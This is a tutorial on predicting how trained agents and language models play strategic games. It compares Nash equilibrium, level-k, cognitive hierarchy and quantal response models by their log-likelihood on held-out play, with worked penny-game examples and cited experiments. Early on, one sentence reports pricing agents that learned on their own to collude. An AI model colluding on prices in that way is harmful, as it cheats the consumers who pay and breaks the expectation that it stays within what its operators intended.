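# Predicting how learned agents play games by comparing behavioural models on held-out data

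## What is being predicted, and why equilibrium may not predict it

Computer programs that learned their behaviour through training now set prices, place bids and negotiate, and the result of each task depends partly on what other players do. Game theory's standard prediction for such situations is the Nash equilibrium, but trained programs often depart from it. Another way to predict their play is to write down several rules they might be using to choose, fit each rule to recorded play, and rank the rules by how well they predict play not used in the fitting. Behavioural game theorists developed this method for human players, and researchers have since applied it to machines.

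A learned agent is a player whose behaviour comes from training. One kind is a reinforcement-learned policy, a program that tries moves, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the moves that brought more of it. Another is a language model, which learned to continue text and becomes a player when someone writes the rules of a game into its prompt and asks for a move. The reinforcement learner has usually played the same game many thousands of times, while the language model is typically given the game in the prompt and has only what it learned about games in training to go on. Either can behave in ways that no programmer specified. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) cites pricing agents that learned by trial and error to collude without being told to.

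### The penny game and its equilibrium

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of moves. With two players who move at the same time and have two moves each, a small table holds all of it. The running example will be this one, the penny game:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Up** | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
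| **Row plays Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The first number in each cell goes to Row and the second to Column. Row wants Up-Left or Down-Right, and Column wants the other two cells. The experimenter sets X, here to 9 or 4. The payoffs come from an experiment that the economist Jack Ochs ran with human players in 1995. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) analyse that experiment in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*.

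A strategy can be a single move or a set of probabilities over moves, called a mixed strategy, such as "Up with probability 0.7, otherwise Down". A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. In the penny game, one player would rather switch at every pair of moves. For example, Column would rather switch to Right at Up-Left, and Row would rather switch to Down at Up-Right. The game therefore has no equilibrium in single moves, so any equilibrium must be mixed.

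To find it, let p be the probability that Row plays Up and q the probability that Column plays Left. Row expects qX from Up and 1 − q from Down. If either move had a higher expected payoff, Row would always play it, so Row mixes only when qX = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/(X + 1). Column expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right, so Column mixes only when p = 1/2. Column therefore plays Left with probability 0.1 when X = 9 and 0.2 when X = 4, and Row plays Up half the time in both cases.

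Most people are surprised that Row's predicted behaviour stays the same even though Row's payoff for Up-Left more than doubles between the two games. It stays the same because Row's probabilities have to keep Column indifferent, and Column's payoffs do not depend on X.

Later calculations use invented data in which learned agents playing Row chose Up 80 times in 100 at X = 9 and 66 times in 100 at X = 4. If each choice were an independent flip of a fair coin, the number of Up choices would have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The counts of 80 and 66 are six and a little over three standard deviations above that mean, so chance is not a plausible explanation for either.

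At X = 9, Row can lean towards Up without lowering its average payoff as long as Column stays at its equilibrium mix, because both of Row's moves then earn 0.9 on average. But if Column notices that Row goes Up 80% of the time, it can respond by always playing Right, which raises Column's average from 0.5 to 0.8 and cuts Row's to 0.2.

Real players lean the same way. *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports three one-shot games of this type, in all of which Row chooses each move 50% of the time in equilibrium. People in Row's seat chose the upper move 48% of the time when the payoffs were symmetric, 96% when that move's top prize was large, and 8% when it was small. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six current language models on another version, which is the penny game with X = 7 once one subtracts a constant from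 each player's payoffs and rescales. With reasoning switched on, the models also favoured the upper move, choosing it in 95 to 99.7% of replies, a stronger lean than the invented figure of 80.

Equilibrium should still be one of the candidates. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategic reasoning, ten language models played 27 games with known exact solutions, and one of them almost always chose an equilibrium move. None of the ten mixed its moves in the equilibrium proportions, though they lost little by this in those games.

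### What a behavioural model is, and how to score one

A behavioural model is a rule that takes a game, and any history of play, and returns a probability for each possible move. Most also have parameters, which are numbers the analyst sets by fitting the rule to data. *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2017) defines a model as a mapping from a game and the model's parameters to predicted probabilities. For repeated play, *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that takes the latest moves and payoff, updates an internal memory and returns probabilities for the next round. The equilibrium is also a behavioural model, and it returns 0.5 for Up whatever X is. Other models include quantal response, in which moves with higher payoffs are more likely but not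 certain, and level-k, which limits how many steps a player reasons about the other.

A model gives each possible move a probability, so scoring it only on whether it got the move right ignores most of its prediction. The usual score is the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the moves the agent actually made. Suppose Row plays Up, Down, Up. A model that always gives Up a probability of 0.8 gave these moves 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. Their product is 0.128, and their logarithms add up to −2.056. A model that always gives both moves 0.5 has a product of 0.125 and a log-likelihood of −2.079. Scores nearer to zero are better, so the first model comes out ahead, but the difference is far too small to mean anything after three moves.

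A third model could beat both by memorising the record. It predicts Up, then Down, then Up, each with certainty, so its log-likelihood is zero, the highest possible. If the agent then plays Up, Up, Down, this model's log-likelihood on the new moves is minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, because it gave the second of them probability zero. The 0.8 model scores −2.056 again. The comparison therefore has to use held-out data, which is recorded play used only for testing, not for fitting any of the models.

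The same arithmetic is a problem for equilibrium, which often gives some moves zero probability. Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten sets of human data covering 142 games. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to some move that at least one person had made, so an unmodified equilibrium model would have scored minus infinity. They fixed this by assuming that players pick a move at random with a small probability fitted to data. The penny game's equilibrium doesn't need this fix because it gives every move a positive probability, but its prediction for Row is still wrong.

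### Four ways an equilibrium prediction fails

A game may have several equilibria, in which case equilibrium gives no single prediction until someone picks one. Goeree and Holt had pairs of people choose effort levels between 110 and 170, where each person earned the lower of the two efforts minus a cost for their own. Any whole number in that range is an equilibrium if both people choose it. Choices clustered near the top of the range when the cost of effort was low and near the bottom when it was high, even though the equilibria were the same in both cases. Wright and Leyton-Brown had the same problem across their data, so they reported three scores for equilibrium, using the best-fitting equilibrium, the worst-fitting one and the average. The best-fitting equilibrium can't be used to forecast, because picking it requires already knowing how people played.

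The agent may not have converged, and a policy partway through training need not be at equilibrium. If a Row agent at X = 9 trains with a partner that still plays Left half the time, Up earns 4.5 on average and Down 0.5, so each update pushes the agent towards Up. At X = 4 the figures are 2 and 0.5, and the push is weaker. The push reverses only once Column has learned to play Right, and the two can then keep cycling around the equilibrium. A policy frozen during this cycle may well play Up 80 times at X = 9 and fewer at X = 4. More practice does not always fix this, at least for people. Goeree and Holt note that Ochs's Row players still favoured the upper move after as many as 50 rounds.

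The agent may also be pursuing something other than the stated payoffs. A designer may have trained it on a reward that differs from the table, or a language model may give weight to fairness although the prompt mentions only points. This can affect an equilibrium prediction indirectly, because Row's equilibrium mix depends on Column's preferences rather than its own. Suppose Column values each point that Row earns at 0.086 of a point of its own. Column is then indifferent when Row plays Up 80% of the time at X = 9, which matches the invented record, and 58% of the time at X = 4, where the record has 66%. Data from one game alone could not have exposed this mismatch. Risk aversion, a common explanation in human experiments, does not help here because it leaves Row's equilibrium at one half, as Goeree and colleagues show.

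Lastly, the agent may react to history. The penny-game equilibrium treats each round separately, but an agent that remembers earlier rounds can repeat what worked or punish moves that hurt it. In game theory, repetition creates a larger game with its own equilibria. John Nash said of an early experiment that the repetition amounted to "one large multi-move game". But the larger game usually has many more equilibria, which brings back the first difficulty. We also can't detect a reaction to history from the totals alone, since 80 Ups in 100 rounds could come from independent choices or from a run of 80 Ups followed by a run of 20 of the other move.

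An experiment from a few years ago shows language models reacting to the history of play. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play two-by-two games for ten rounds. Each prompt contained the rules and everything that had happened so far. They set the temperature, which governs randomness in the output, to zero, so that a model always gave its most likely answer.

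One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 8 points each, two who defect get 5 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Both players know that round ten is the last, so they should defect there. Cooperating in round nine then can't secure cooperation in round ten, so they should defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Equilibrium therefore predicts defection in all ten rounds. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. With a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, it defected in all nine remaining rounds. The equilibrium prediction was thus wrong in every round with the first partner and right in nine of ten with the second, even though the payoffs were the same. When the prompt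 added that the other player can make mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating.

In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. If they agree, the player who prefers that option gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they disagree, neither gets any. People often settle into taking turns. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the options. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every round and earned 50 points, when it could have earned 85 by going along with the alternation. Its play was not a best reply to the program's fixed pattern, so the existence of several equilibria doesn't explain the result. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's moves, it did so correctly from the fifth round on, and when they had it predict before choosing, it began to alternate.

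These results come from older models and cannot be assumed to hold for later ones. Affonso tested 25 newer models and found cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 1.5% to 71.5%. In the tenth and last round, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had stayed above 54% through round nine, dropped to zero. An analyst who wants to predict a particular agent therefore needs data on how that agent has played.

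### Predicting moves and explaining them

A model can predict an agent's moves well and still be wrong about the process that produced them. In the symmetric version of Foster's game, all six agents playing Row chose Up about half the time, as equilibrium predicts. But instead of mixing, they nearly always picked whichever action the prompt listed first, and Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts. A model that predicts 0.5 fits the pooled total almost perfectly, but it would fail if the prompts always listed Up first.

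Wright and Leyton-Brown also found that the established model that best predicted their human data, which combines noisy choice with limited steps of reasoning, had fitted parameters that did not match the psychological meanings its inventors had given them. Wang and colleagues used a computer search to find programs that predict play in repeated rock-paper-scissors. They warn that the best-predicting programs may not match the actual causes of behaviour, and treat them as hypotheses. Such a program may be enough to forecast the next hundred moves under unchanged conditions. To test a claim about why the agent moves as it does, researchers need to change the supposed cause, such as the order of the options or the partner's first move, and check whether the play changes as the model predicts.

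## Collecting play that can tell the models apart

Recorded play can rank two models only in games where their predictions differ. If both give Up a probability of 0.5, each move changes their log-likelihoods by the same amount, so more rounds won't separate them. An analyst can identify such games before collecting any play, because a model's prediction for a single decision depends only on the payoffs and the model's parameters. The analyst can therefore list the candidate models, compute what each predicts in every game that could be run, and keep the games where the predictions differ most.

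### Comparing predictions in advance

We consider four candidate models for the penny game. The first predicts coin-flipping, and the second predicts the Nash equilibrium. The third predicts a level-1 player, which plays the best response to a coin-flipping opponent. The fourth predicts a level-2 player, which plays the best response to a level-1 opponent. We assume that a player flips a coin when two moves give it the same payoff.

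| Candidate | Row's chance of Up, X = 1 | X = 4 | X = 9 | Column's chance of Left, X = 1 | X = 4 | X = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipping | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Level 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Level 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When X = 1, all the candidate models make the same predictions, so that version of the game can't help rank them. At the larger prizes, Row's moves still can't distinguish coin-flipping from equilibrium, or level 1 from level 2. Column's moves can distinguish both of those pairs but not coin-flipping from level 1, so the agent has to play both roles.

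The further apart two models' predictions are, the fewer moves it takes to tell the models apart. If the true probability of a move is p and a rival model assigns it probability r, the true model gains an average of p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) in log-likelihood over the rival per move. If Column plays the equilibrium and the rival model predicts coin-flipping, the average gain is 0.19 at X = 4 and 0.37 at X = 9. A lead of 3, which means the record is about 20 times as probable under one model as under the other, takes about 16 moves to reach at X = 4 and about 8 at X = 9.

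Models with parameters are harder to separate, because fitting can pull their predictions together. The fairness explanation for the invented record, in which Column cares a little about Row's points, predicts 80% Up at X = 9. A noisy model predicts the same if Row treats Column as a coin-flipper and picks Up with odds of e^(λ(X − 1)/2) to 1, where λ sets how strongly Row favours the better move and equals 0.35. At X = 4 the noisy model predicts 63% and the fairness model 58%, so if the noisy model is right, it takes nearly 700 moves to build a lead of 3. At X = 11 the predictions are 85% and 94%, and about 53 moves are enough. This difference is hard to see from the payoff table, but it takes only a few minutes to calculate.

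Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has the same defect as the penny game at X = 1, because its equilibrium is uniform play, with each move played a third of the time. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) changes the payoffs so that the equilibrium is a quarter Rock, a half Paper and a quarter Scissors. Equilibrium and uniform play then differ but are still close, and the formula again gives about 51 moves for a lead of 3.

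### Games built to separate levels of reasoning

With level-k models, different depths of reasoning can lead to the same move. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of two players who claim items from a pool and get nothing if their claims exceed it. If a level-0 player claims some bundle, a level-1 player claims the rest, and a level-2 player, responding to level 1, claims the original bundle, so an observer who sees only the claims can't distinguish level 0 from level 2.

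Their remedy is to use games that are "level-K distinguishable". In these games, each level's move is the best reply to the move one level below, starting from the level-0 move, and no move appears twice between level 0 and level K. They built one new game and adapted three familiar ones to meet this condition.

| Game | Rules | Moves from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Choose 50 to 70 and receive that number, plus 24 for being exactly 2 below the opponent or 8 for being exactly 1 below | 70, 68, 66 … 50 |
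| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 and pay the bid whatever happens; the higher bid wins 12, and a tie gives each player 6 | 0, 1, 2 … 10 |
| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20 and receive it if the two demands total 20 or less; otherwise the lower demand earns 80% of itself and the other earns nothing | 20, 19, 18 … 11, 9 |
| Ring 11–20 | Five players in a ring choose 1 to 20 and receive that number, plus 10 for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour and 3 for being exactly 7 above the right one | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

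In the modified 11–20 game, for instance, a level-0 player ignores the bonuses and takes 70. Against 70, choosing 68 earns 92, while 69 earns 77 and 70 earns 70, so a level-1 player chooses 68.

A player could produce most of the moves in the first three rows by working out one step and repeating it. In the ring game, this shortcut fails at level 4. When the neighbours play 11, subtracting 3 again gives 8, which earns 18 with its bonus, while playing 20 earns 20 and playing 18 earns 21. A player who merely keeps subtracting therefore departs from the sequence at that level. The sequence returns to 20 after level 9, so a play of 20 could mean level 0 or level 10, and Zhang and Sarkar left the level-10 trials of that game out of their accuracy figures.

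The condition separates levels from one another but doesn't guarantee that they differ from equilibrium or noisy choice, so an analyst who is also considering those models still has to compute their predictions.

An agent needs some evidence about its opponent to reply at the right level. In a quarter of the trials, the prompt describes the opponent's level. In the rest, the agent can request 30 of the opponent's past moves and has to infer the level. Zhang and Sarkar generated these moves with a noisy-choice rule, in which the chance of each move is proportional to e^(λu). Here u is the move's payoff against the level below, rescaled from 0 for the worst move to 1 for the best, and λ is 1, 3 or 10.

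How much the agent can learn about its opponent depends on λ. For a level-1 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, the telltale move is 68. Depending on λ, the formula gives it a probability of 0.10, 0.30 or 0.96, so it appears about 3, 9 or 29 times in 30 moves. An agent that misjudges the opponent at λ = 1 may therefore have seen too little evidence of the opponent's level.

Zhang and Sarkar point out two flaws in their design. A level-0 opponent plays one fixed number when the prompt describes it but plays at random in the records, so "level-0" refers to two different opponents. The prompts also describe opponents in ordinary words up to level 3 but name the level from 4 upwards, so a change in play between levels 3 and 4 could come from the depth of reasoning or from the wording.

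### Choosing opponents

The choice of opponent, like the choice of payoffs, can make two different models predict the same moves. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) has language models play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against four fixed opponents. One always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random, and one plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Suppose the two candidate models of an agent are "always cooperates" and "plays tit-for-tat". Against the cooperator or the tit-for-tat opponent, both predict cooperation in all ten rounds. Their predictions differ in nine rounds against the defector and in four or five, on average, against the random player.

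When an agent plays only against a copy of itself, the situations that would tell the behavioural models apart may never come up. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had this problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but in his variant the responder gets 40. People tend to reject offers below about 30, so a responder that copies people and one that follows the new payoffs would behave differently only for offers between 30 and 40. Seven of nine language models never made themselves an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf then gave every responder the same schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50, twenty times each, and one model in twelve had a threshold of 40.

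### What counts as one observation

The numbers of moves worked out so far hold only if every move is independent of the others. Rounds of the same match are not independent, because each move can respond to earlier ones and anything peculiar to the match affects all of them. If any two rounds of the same match have a correlation of r, then by a standard formula, n rounds in matches of m rounds each are equivalent to n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent observations. With r = 0.1, one match of 300 rounds is equivalent to about 10 independent observations, while ten matches of 30 rounds are equivalent to about 77.

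Play can also drift over a long match. Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, play 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. With one prompt, Paper made up 37% of moves in the first hundred rounds and 53% afterwards.

For a reinforcement-learned agent, the unit to sample depends on the claim. An analyst needs many separate matches by one finished policy to predict that policy, but several training runs, each from its own random seed, to support a claim about the training method. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a small language model by reinforcement learning to find equilibria. The models trained from three seeds solved 58%, 40% and 14% of unseen five-by-five games. More test games would make each percentage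 more precise but would not reduce the differences between runs. With only three runs, a conventional 95% interval for the method's average extends from below zero to about 92%.

For a language model, the smallest sensible unit is a fresh conversation, though even separate conversations can produce the same reply. Foster started a new conversation for every decision and used 12 versions of each prompt. To make them, he used three pairs of letters as move names, assigned each pair both ways, and listed it in both orders. With reasoning on, Google's Gemma 4 model chose the upper move in all 40 replies to 65 of the 72 prompt versions at the two larger prizes. Forty identical replies to one prompt are almost no evidence of how the model would answer a different wording, so Foster based his error estimates on the 12 versions rather than on single replies.

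When Zhang and Sarkar resampled whole groups of trials that shared a game and a setting, the interval for their pooled result was 7.6 times wider than when they treated each trial as independent. Because interval width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, this is equivalent to having about 1/58 as many independent trials.

Claims about language models in general also require data from several models. Bin Tareaf ran twelve in the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and their average cooperation rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Whatever the unit, the analyst should choose it before collecting data and put all of a unit's data on the same side of the held-out split.

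### What to record

A behavioural model can use only what the analyst wrote down, and nobody can reconstruct most of the following later.

- The exact model version, and who served it. Zhang and Sarkar reached their models through a service that could pass successive requests to different providers, so they logged the provider at every turn. For a reinforcement-learned agent, the equivalents are the seed, the stage of training and the partners it trained with.
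- The temperature and other sampling settings. Zhang and Sarkar report these as sent, because a provider may ignore or alter them.
- The reasoning setting. It can matter as much as the payoffs: asking one of Bin Tareaf's models to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 percentage points.
- The full prompt, including the names of the moves and their order.
- The history that the agent could see. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), each prompt shows only the latest ten rounds. A learning model fitted to the whole match would use information that the agent never had.
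- The opponent's policy, as the rule or code that produced its moves. A label such as "level 0" is not enough.
- Invalid answers, and what happened to them. The researchers behind *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) discarded anything other than the two permitted letters and asked again. Zhang and Sarkar counted a trial without a move as wrong. If an agent fails to answer mostly when it leans towards one move, discarding those trials distorts the frequencies.

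Providers can also compromise independence without the analyst noticing. Vidler and Walsh worried that OpenAI's system would return stored answers to identical prompts, so they changed access keys regularly and added a unique identifier to each one-shot prompt. Such an identifier is part of the prompt, so it belongs in the record too.

### Sampling moves or reading out probabilities

Recording moves works with any agent, but estimating a probability precisely this way takes many moves. By Foster's figures, when the true share is one half, the margin of error is about nine percentage points with 120 replies and about 4.5 with 480, even if all replies are independent.

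Sometimes the analyst can read the move probabilities directly. Many reinforcement-learned policies compute a probability for each move before drawing one. A language model does something similar for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the model must answer immediately with one of two letters, each standing for a move, and the analyst can see the token probabilities, those of the two letters give the move probabilities without sampling error. Anyone running an open-weight model can see the token probabilities, but a commercial provider may not reveal them.

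The temperature has to match, because sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. A model that favours Up by 80 to 20 at a temperature of 1 plays Up 94% of the time at 0.5 and 67% of the time at 2.

Reading out fails when the model reasons first, because that reasoning may have already settled the choice before the final letter. Another attempt could produce different reasoning and a different letter. The overall probability of a letter is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, and in practice one estimates it by sampling whole replies. Asking the model to state its probabilities can't replace this sampling, because its choices may not match them.

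### Games the model already knows

Famous games appear many times in the text that language models are trained on, so a model may reproduce a known answer instead of working one out. Nie and colleagues report that a model with perfect accuracy on textbook games found near-equilibrium strategies in 34% of random two-by-two games, 18% of three-by-three and 2% of five-by-five, even counting the best of four attempts. Choosing the move with the best worst case succeeded in 72% of the two-by-two games. The comparison changes the games as well as removing their names, so some of the drop may come from harder arithmetic.

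A cleaner test changes one thing at a time. Bin Tareaf ran each game in its familiar form, then with a new story and new move names but the same payoffs, then with shifted numbers as well, and finally with payoffs that make the familiar result unprofitable. He also asked the models separately whether they recognised the games. In the ultimatum variant that pays 40 for rejection, one model rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though rejecting them would have earned it more. Its cutoff was close to the human one.

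Naming an experiment in the prompt can change how a model behaves. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) covers psychological experiments rather than games, including one in which a unanimous group gives a wrong answer. One model conformed 83% of the time when the prompt named this experiment and never when it didn't. Two other models hardly changed.

The usual precautions are to leave out the game's name and story and to rename its moves. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) recodes Rock, Paper and Scissors for this reason. Changing the numbers can also show whether a model is reciting a memorised answer. In a common guessing game, players choose a number from 0 to 100 and aim for two thirds of the average. The textbook answers include 33 and 22. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi,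 Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) moved the range to 100–200, where both answers are invalid. Of the two Claude models it tested, both now old, the more capable one gave valid guesses less often.

Disguising a game under a new name can introduce a new bias while removing an old one. Swapping only the order of the two actions lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in one of Bin Tareaf's models. Using several disguises, balanced as in Foster's 12 versions, lets the analyst measure that bias. If the aim is to forecast play in a famous game under its own name, the data should come from that game under that name, including any play the model recites from its training.

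### Poor randomisation

Language models are also bad at choosing at random. Vidler and Walsh found that GPT-4o-mini played Rock in 77% of one-shot games, averaged over seven prompts, and in 90% when the prompt told it to choose randomly. Newer models still have the problem. Foster asked six of them to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%, with no opponent or payoffs. None did so reliably, even when shown their own earlier choices. A tool that returned random numbers helped a great deal.

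This matters for the ranking because an agent's record can be lopsided because of the strategy it chose or because it failed to carry that strategy out. Foster's task separates these causes, and an analyst can run it with the same letters and settings as the game. Suppose an agent told to pick J half the time picks it 80 times in 100. If J was also the name for Up in the penny game, 80 Ups at X = 9 are no evidence that the agent responds to the prize.

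## Candidate models for a single decision

Most models of one-shot play turn a payoff table into move probabilities in two steps. First, they assume what the agent expects the other player to do, which gives each of the agent's moves an expected payoff. Then they convert those expected payoffs into probabilities. The models differ mainly in how accurate they assume the agent's expectations are and how reliably they assume it picks the move with the highest expected payoff.

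### Uniform play and equilibrium

Uniform play gives each of n moves a probability of 1/n. It has no parameters and serves as a baseline. If a model can't predict held-out data better than uniform play, its use of the payoffs hasn't improved its predictions.

Nash equilibrium assumes correct expectations and flawless choice. It has no parameters either, but Wright and Leyton-Brown's fix for its zero probabilities adds one, the probability ε of a random move:

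P(move) = (1 − ε) × equilibrium probability + ε/n

With ε = 0.4 and X = 9, the predicted probability of Left rises from 0.10 to 0.26, but that of Up stays at 0.50 for any ε. When they fitted ε to human play, random moves made up well over half of the prediction. They consider this a strong argument against using equilibrium to predict how people play a game for the first time.

### Limited steps of reasoning

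In the standard level-k model, level 0 chooses uniformly at random and each higher level plays the best reply to the level below. When X = 9, Row plays Up at levels 1 and 2 and a level-2 Column plays Right, as the earlier table of predictions showed. A level-3 Row therefore plays Down, and from level 1 onwards Row's moves repeat the cycle Up, Up, Down, Down.

No agent plays this consistently, so analysts add errors to the model. In the noisy level-1 model, a share ε of moves is random and the rest are best replies. Up then has probability (1 − ε) + ε/2, and ε = 0.4 gives 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.80, which matches the frequency of Up in the invented record. Wright and Leyton-Brown define ε differently, as the chance of a move that is not a best reply, so their ε would be 0.2 here. Their full model has four parameters: the shares of level-1 and level-2 players and an error rate for each.

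Those parameters can be hard to tell apart. In the penny game, a population of 40% level-0 players and 60% flawless level-1 players also plays Up 80% of the time. The same ambiguity affected the pooled human data, where the 95% interval for the share of level-0 players ran from 1% to 42%.

The Poisson cognitive hierarchy drops the errors and lets each level respond to the mixture of all lower levels. The share of players at level m is f(m) = e^(−τ)τ^m/m!, and the one parameter, τ, is the average level. With τ = 0.916, levels 0 to 3 make up 40%, 37%, 17% and 5% of players. A level-3 Row responds to Columns of levels 0 and 1, who flip coins, and of level 2, who play Right. Weighted by their shares, these Columns play Left 41% of the time, so at X = 9 Up earns 3.7 and Down 0.6. The level-3 Row therefore plays Up, whereas in the level-k model it plays Down. Every Row above level 0 plays Up and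 level 0 flips a coin, so the predicted probability of Up is 1 − f(0)/2 = 0.80.

Colin Camerer and colleagues, who introduced this model, suggested τ = 1.5 for people, which would give Up a probability of 89%. Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate from the pooled data is between 0.70 and 0.76, which gives 75 to 77%. An analyst should therefore refit τ for each new population of players rather than use a published value.

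An estimated level also depends on the model used to estimate it. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) fitted level-k and the Poisson hierarchy to the play of six older language models in 15 games. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average level of the six under level-k (1.13) but the third highest under the Poisson hierarchy (0.75). "This agent reasons one step ahead" is therefore a claim about a fitted model, and another model that fits about as well may give a different level.

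### What level 0 does

Level-0 behaviour is what a player does without reasoning about the other player's aims. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) argues for specifying it carefully because many players may behave this way and because the predictions for every higher level depend on it.

In the penny game, changing the level-0 rule reverses the prediction for a level-2 Row. If level-0 players choose uniformly at random, a level-2 Row plays Up. Suppose instead that level-0 players go for the largest payoff on offer. A level-0 Row then plays Up, while a level-0 Column, whose largest payoff is 1 for either action, still chooses at random. A level-1 Column replies to Up with Right, so a level-2 Row plays Down.

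Wright and Leyton-Brown looked for a level-0 rule that works in any game. Their simpler recommendation combines four features, each of which marks one or more moves:

- the move with the highest possible payoff
- the move with the best worst case
- the move that could lead to the most equal outcome
- in symmetric games, the move that pays best if both players choose it.

Each feature f(a) equals 1 for a move it marks and 0 otherwise, and the analyst ignores any feature that doesn't distinguish between the moves. The probability of a move is

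P(a) = [w₀ + Σ w_f f(a)] / Σ_b [w₀ + Σ w_f f(b)]

where the weights w_f are fitted and w₀ is the weight on uniform play. This rule improved the held-out predictions of all three models they tried it with: level-k, the Poisson hierarchy and a version of the hierarchy with noisy choice. The two weaker models gained most. Fairness received by far the largest weight of the four features. Adding a fifth or sixth feature improved the fit to the training data but made held-out predictions worse.

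A larger version adds graded features, so that a payoff of 9 raises a move's probability more than a payoff of 4 does. Only the highest-payoff feature distinguishes Row's moves in the penny game. Its graded form gives Up 9/10 at X = 9 and 4/5 at X = 4. With a weight of 6/7 on this feature and 1/7 on uniform play, Up has probability 0.80 at X = 9 and 0.725 at X = 4. So an agent can play Up more often when the prize is larger without thinking about Column.

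These features deliberately leave out presentation, such as the order in which the moves appear. This is a serious gap for language models, since Foster found them picking whichever action the prompt listed first. An analyst can add "listed first" as another feature. Wright and Leyton-Brown report that Crawford and Iriberri did something similar for human players, making positions such as "leftmost" part of level 0 in a hide-and-seek game.

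The freedom to adapt level 0 to each game is also a weakness, because the analyst can always pick a level 0 that gives the right answer. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the "11–20" Game*, complain that without general rules for choosing level 0, adapting it to each game is like "doing theory with a dummy variable". Fixing the level-0 rule before seeing the test games, or fitting one set of weights to all the games, limits this freedom.

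### Noisy choice and quantal response equilibrium

A fixed error rate treats all mistakes alike, whether they cost 4 points or a hundredth of a point. Logit quantal response makes costly mistakes rarer. If u(a) is the expected payoff of move a, then

P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ_b e^(λu(b))

When the precision λ is 0, play is uniform, and as λ grows towards infinity, play approaches best replies. With two moves, the formula gives the probability of choosing a move as σ(λd), where d is that move's expected payoff minus the other's and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. The noisy model used earlier to choose games is the case in which Row expects Column to play each move with probability 1/2, so d = (X − 1)/2.

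Adding a constant to every payoff does not change these probabilities, but multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. A λ estimated in cents is therefore 100 times too small for payoffs in dollars. Wright and Leyton-Brown converted all their games to expected cents before fitting. When a language model plays for points in a prompt, the points have no exchange rate with money, so λ is meaningful only relative to the points used.

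The formula still needs an expectation about the other player. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, closed the model by making expectations correct: each player responds noisily to the other's actual, noisy behaviour. In the penny game this gives two equations,

p = σ(λ((X + 1)q − 1))

q = σ(λ(1 − 2p))

where p is the probability of Up and q that of Left. The brackets hold Row's gain from Up over Down and Column's gain from Left over Right.

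We can solve these equations by starting with a guess and substituting repeatedly. With X = 9, λ = 0.409 and a starting guess of q = 0.5, Row's equation gives p = 0.837. Column's equation then gives q = 0.432, which is lower than the guess because Row plays Up so often. Substituting this q into Row's equation lowers p to 0.795, and after a few more rounds the values settle at p = 0.800 and q = 0.439. These values are a fixed point, meaning that the equations return them unchanged. In this game each λ has exactly one solution. When a game has several, analysts usually follow the branch of solutions that starts from uniform play at λ = 0.

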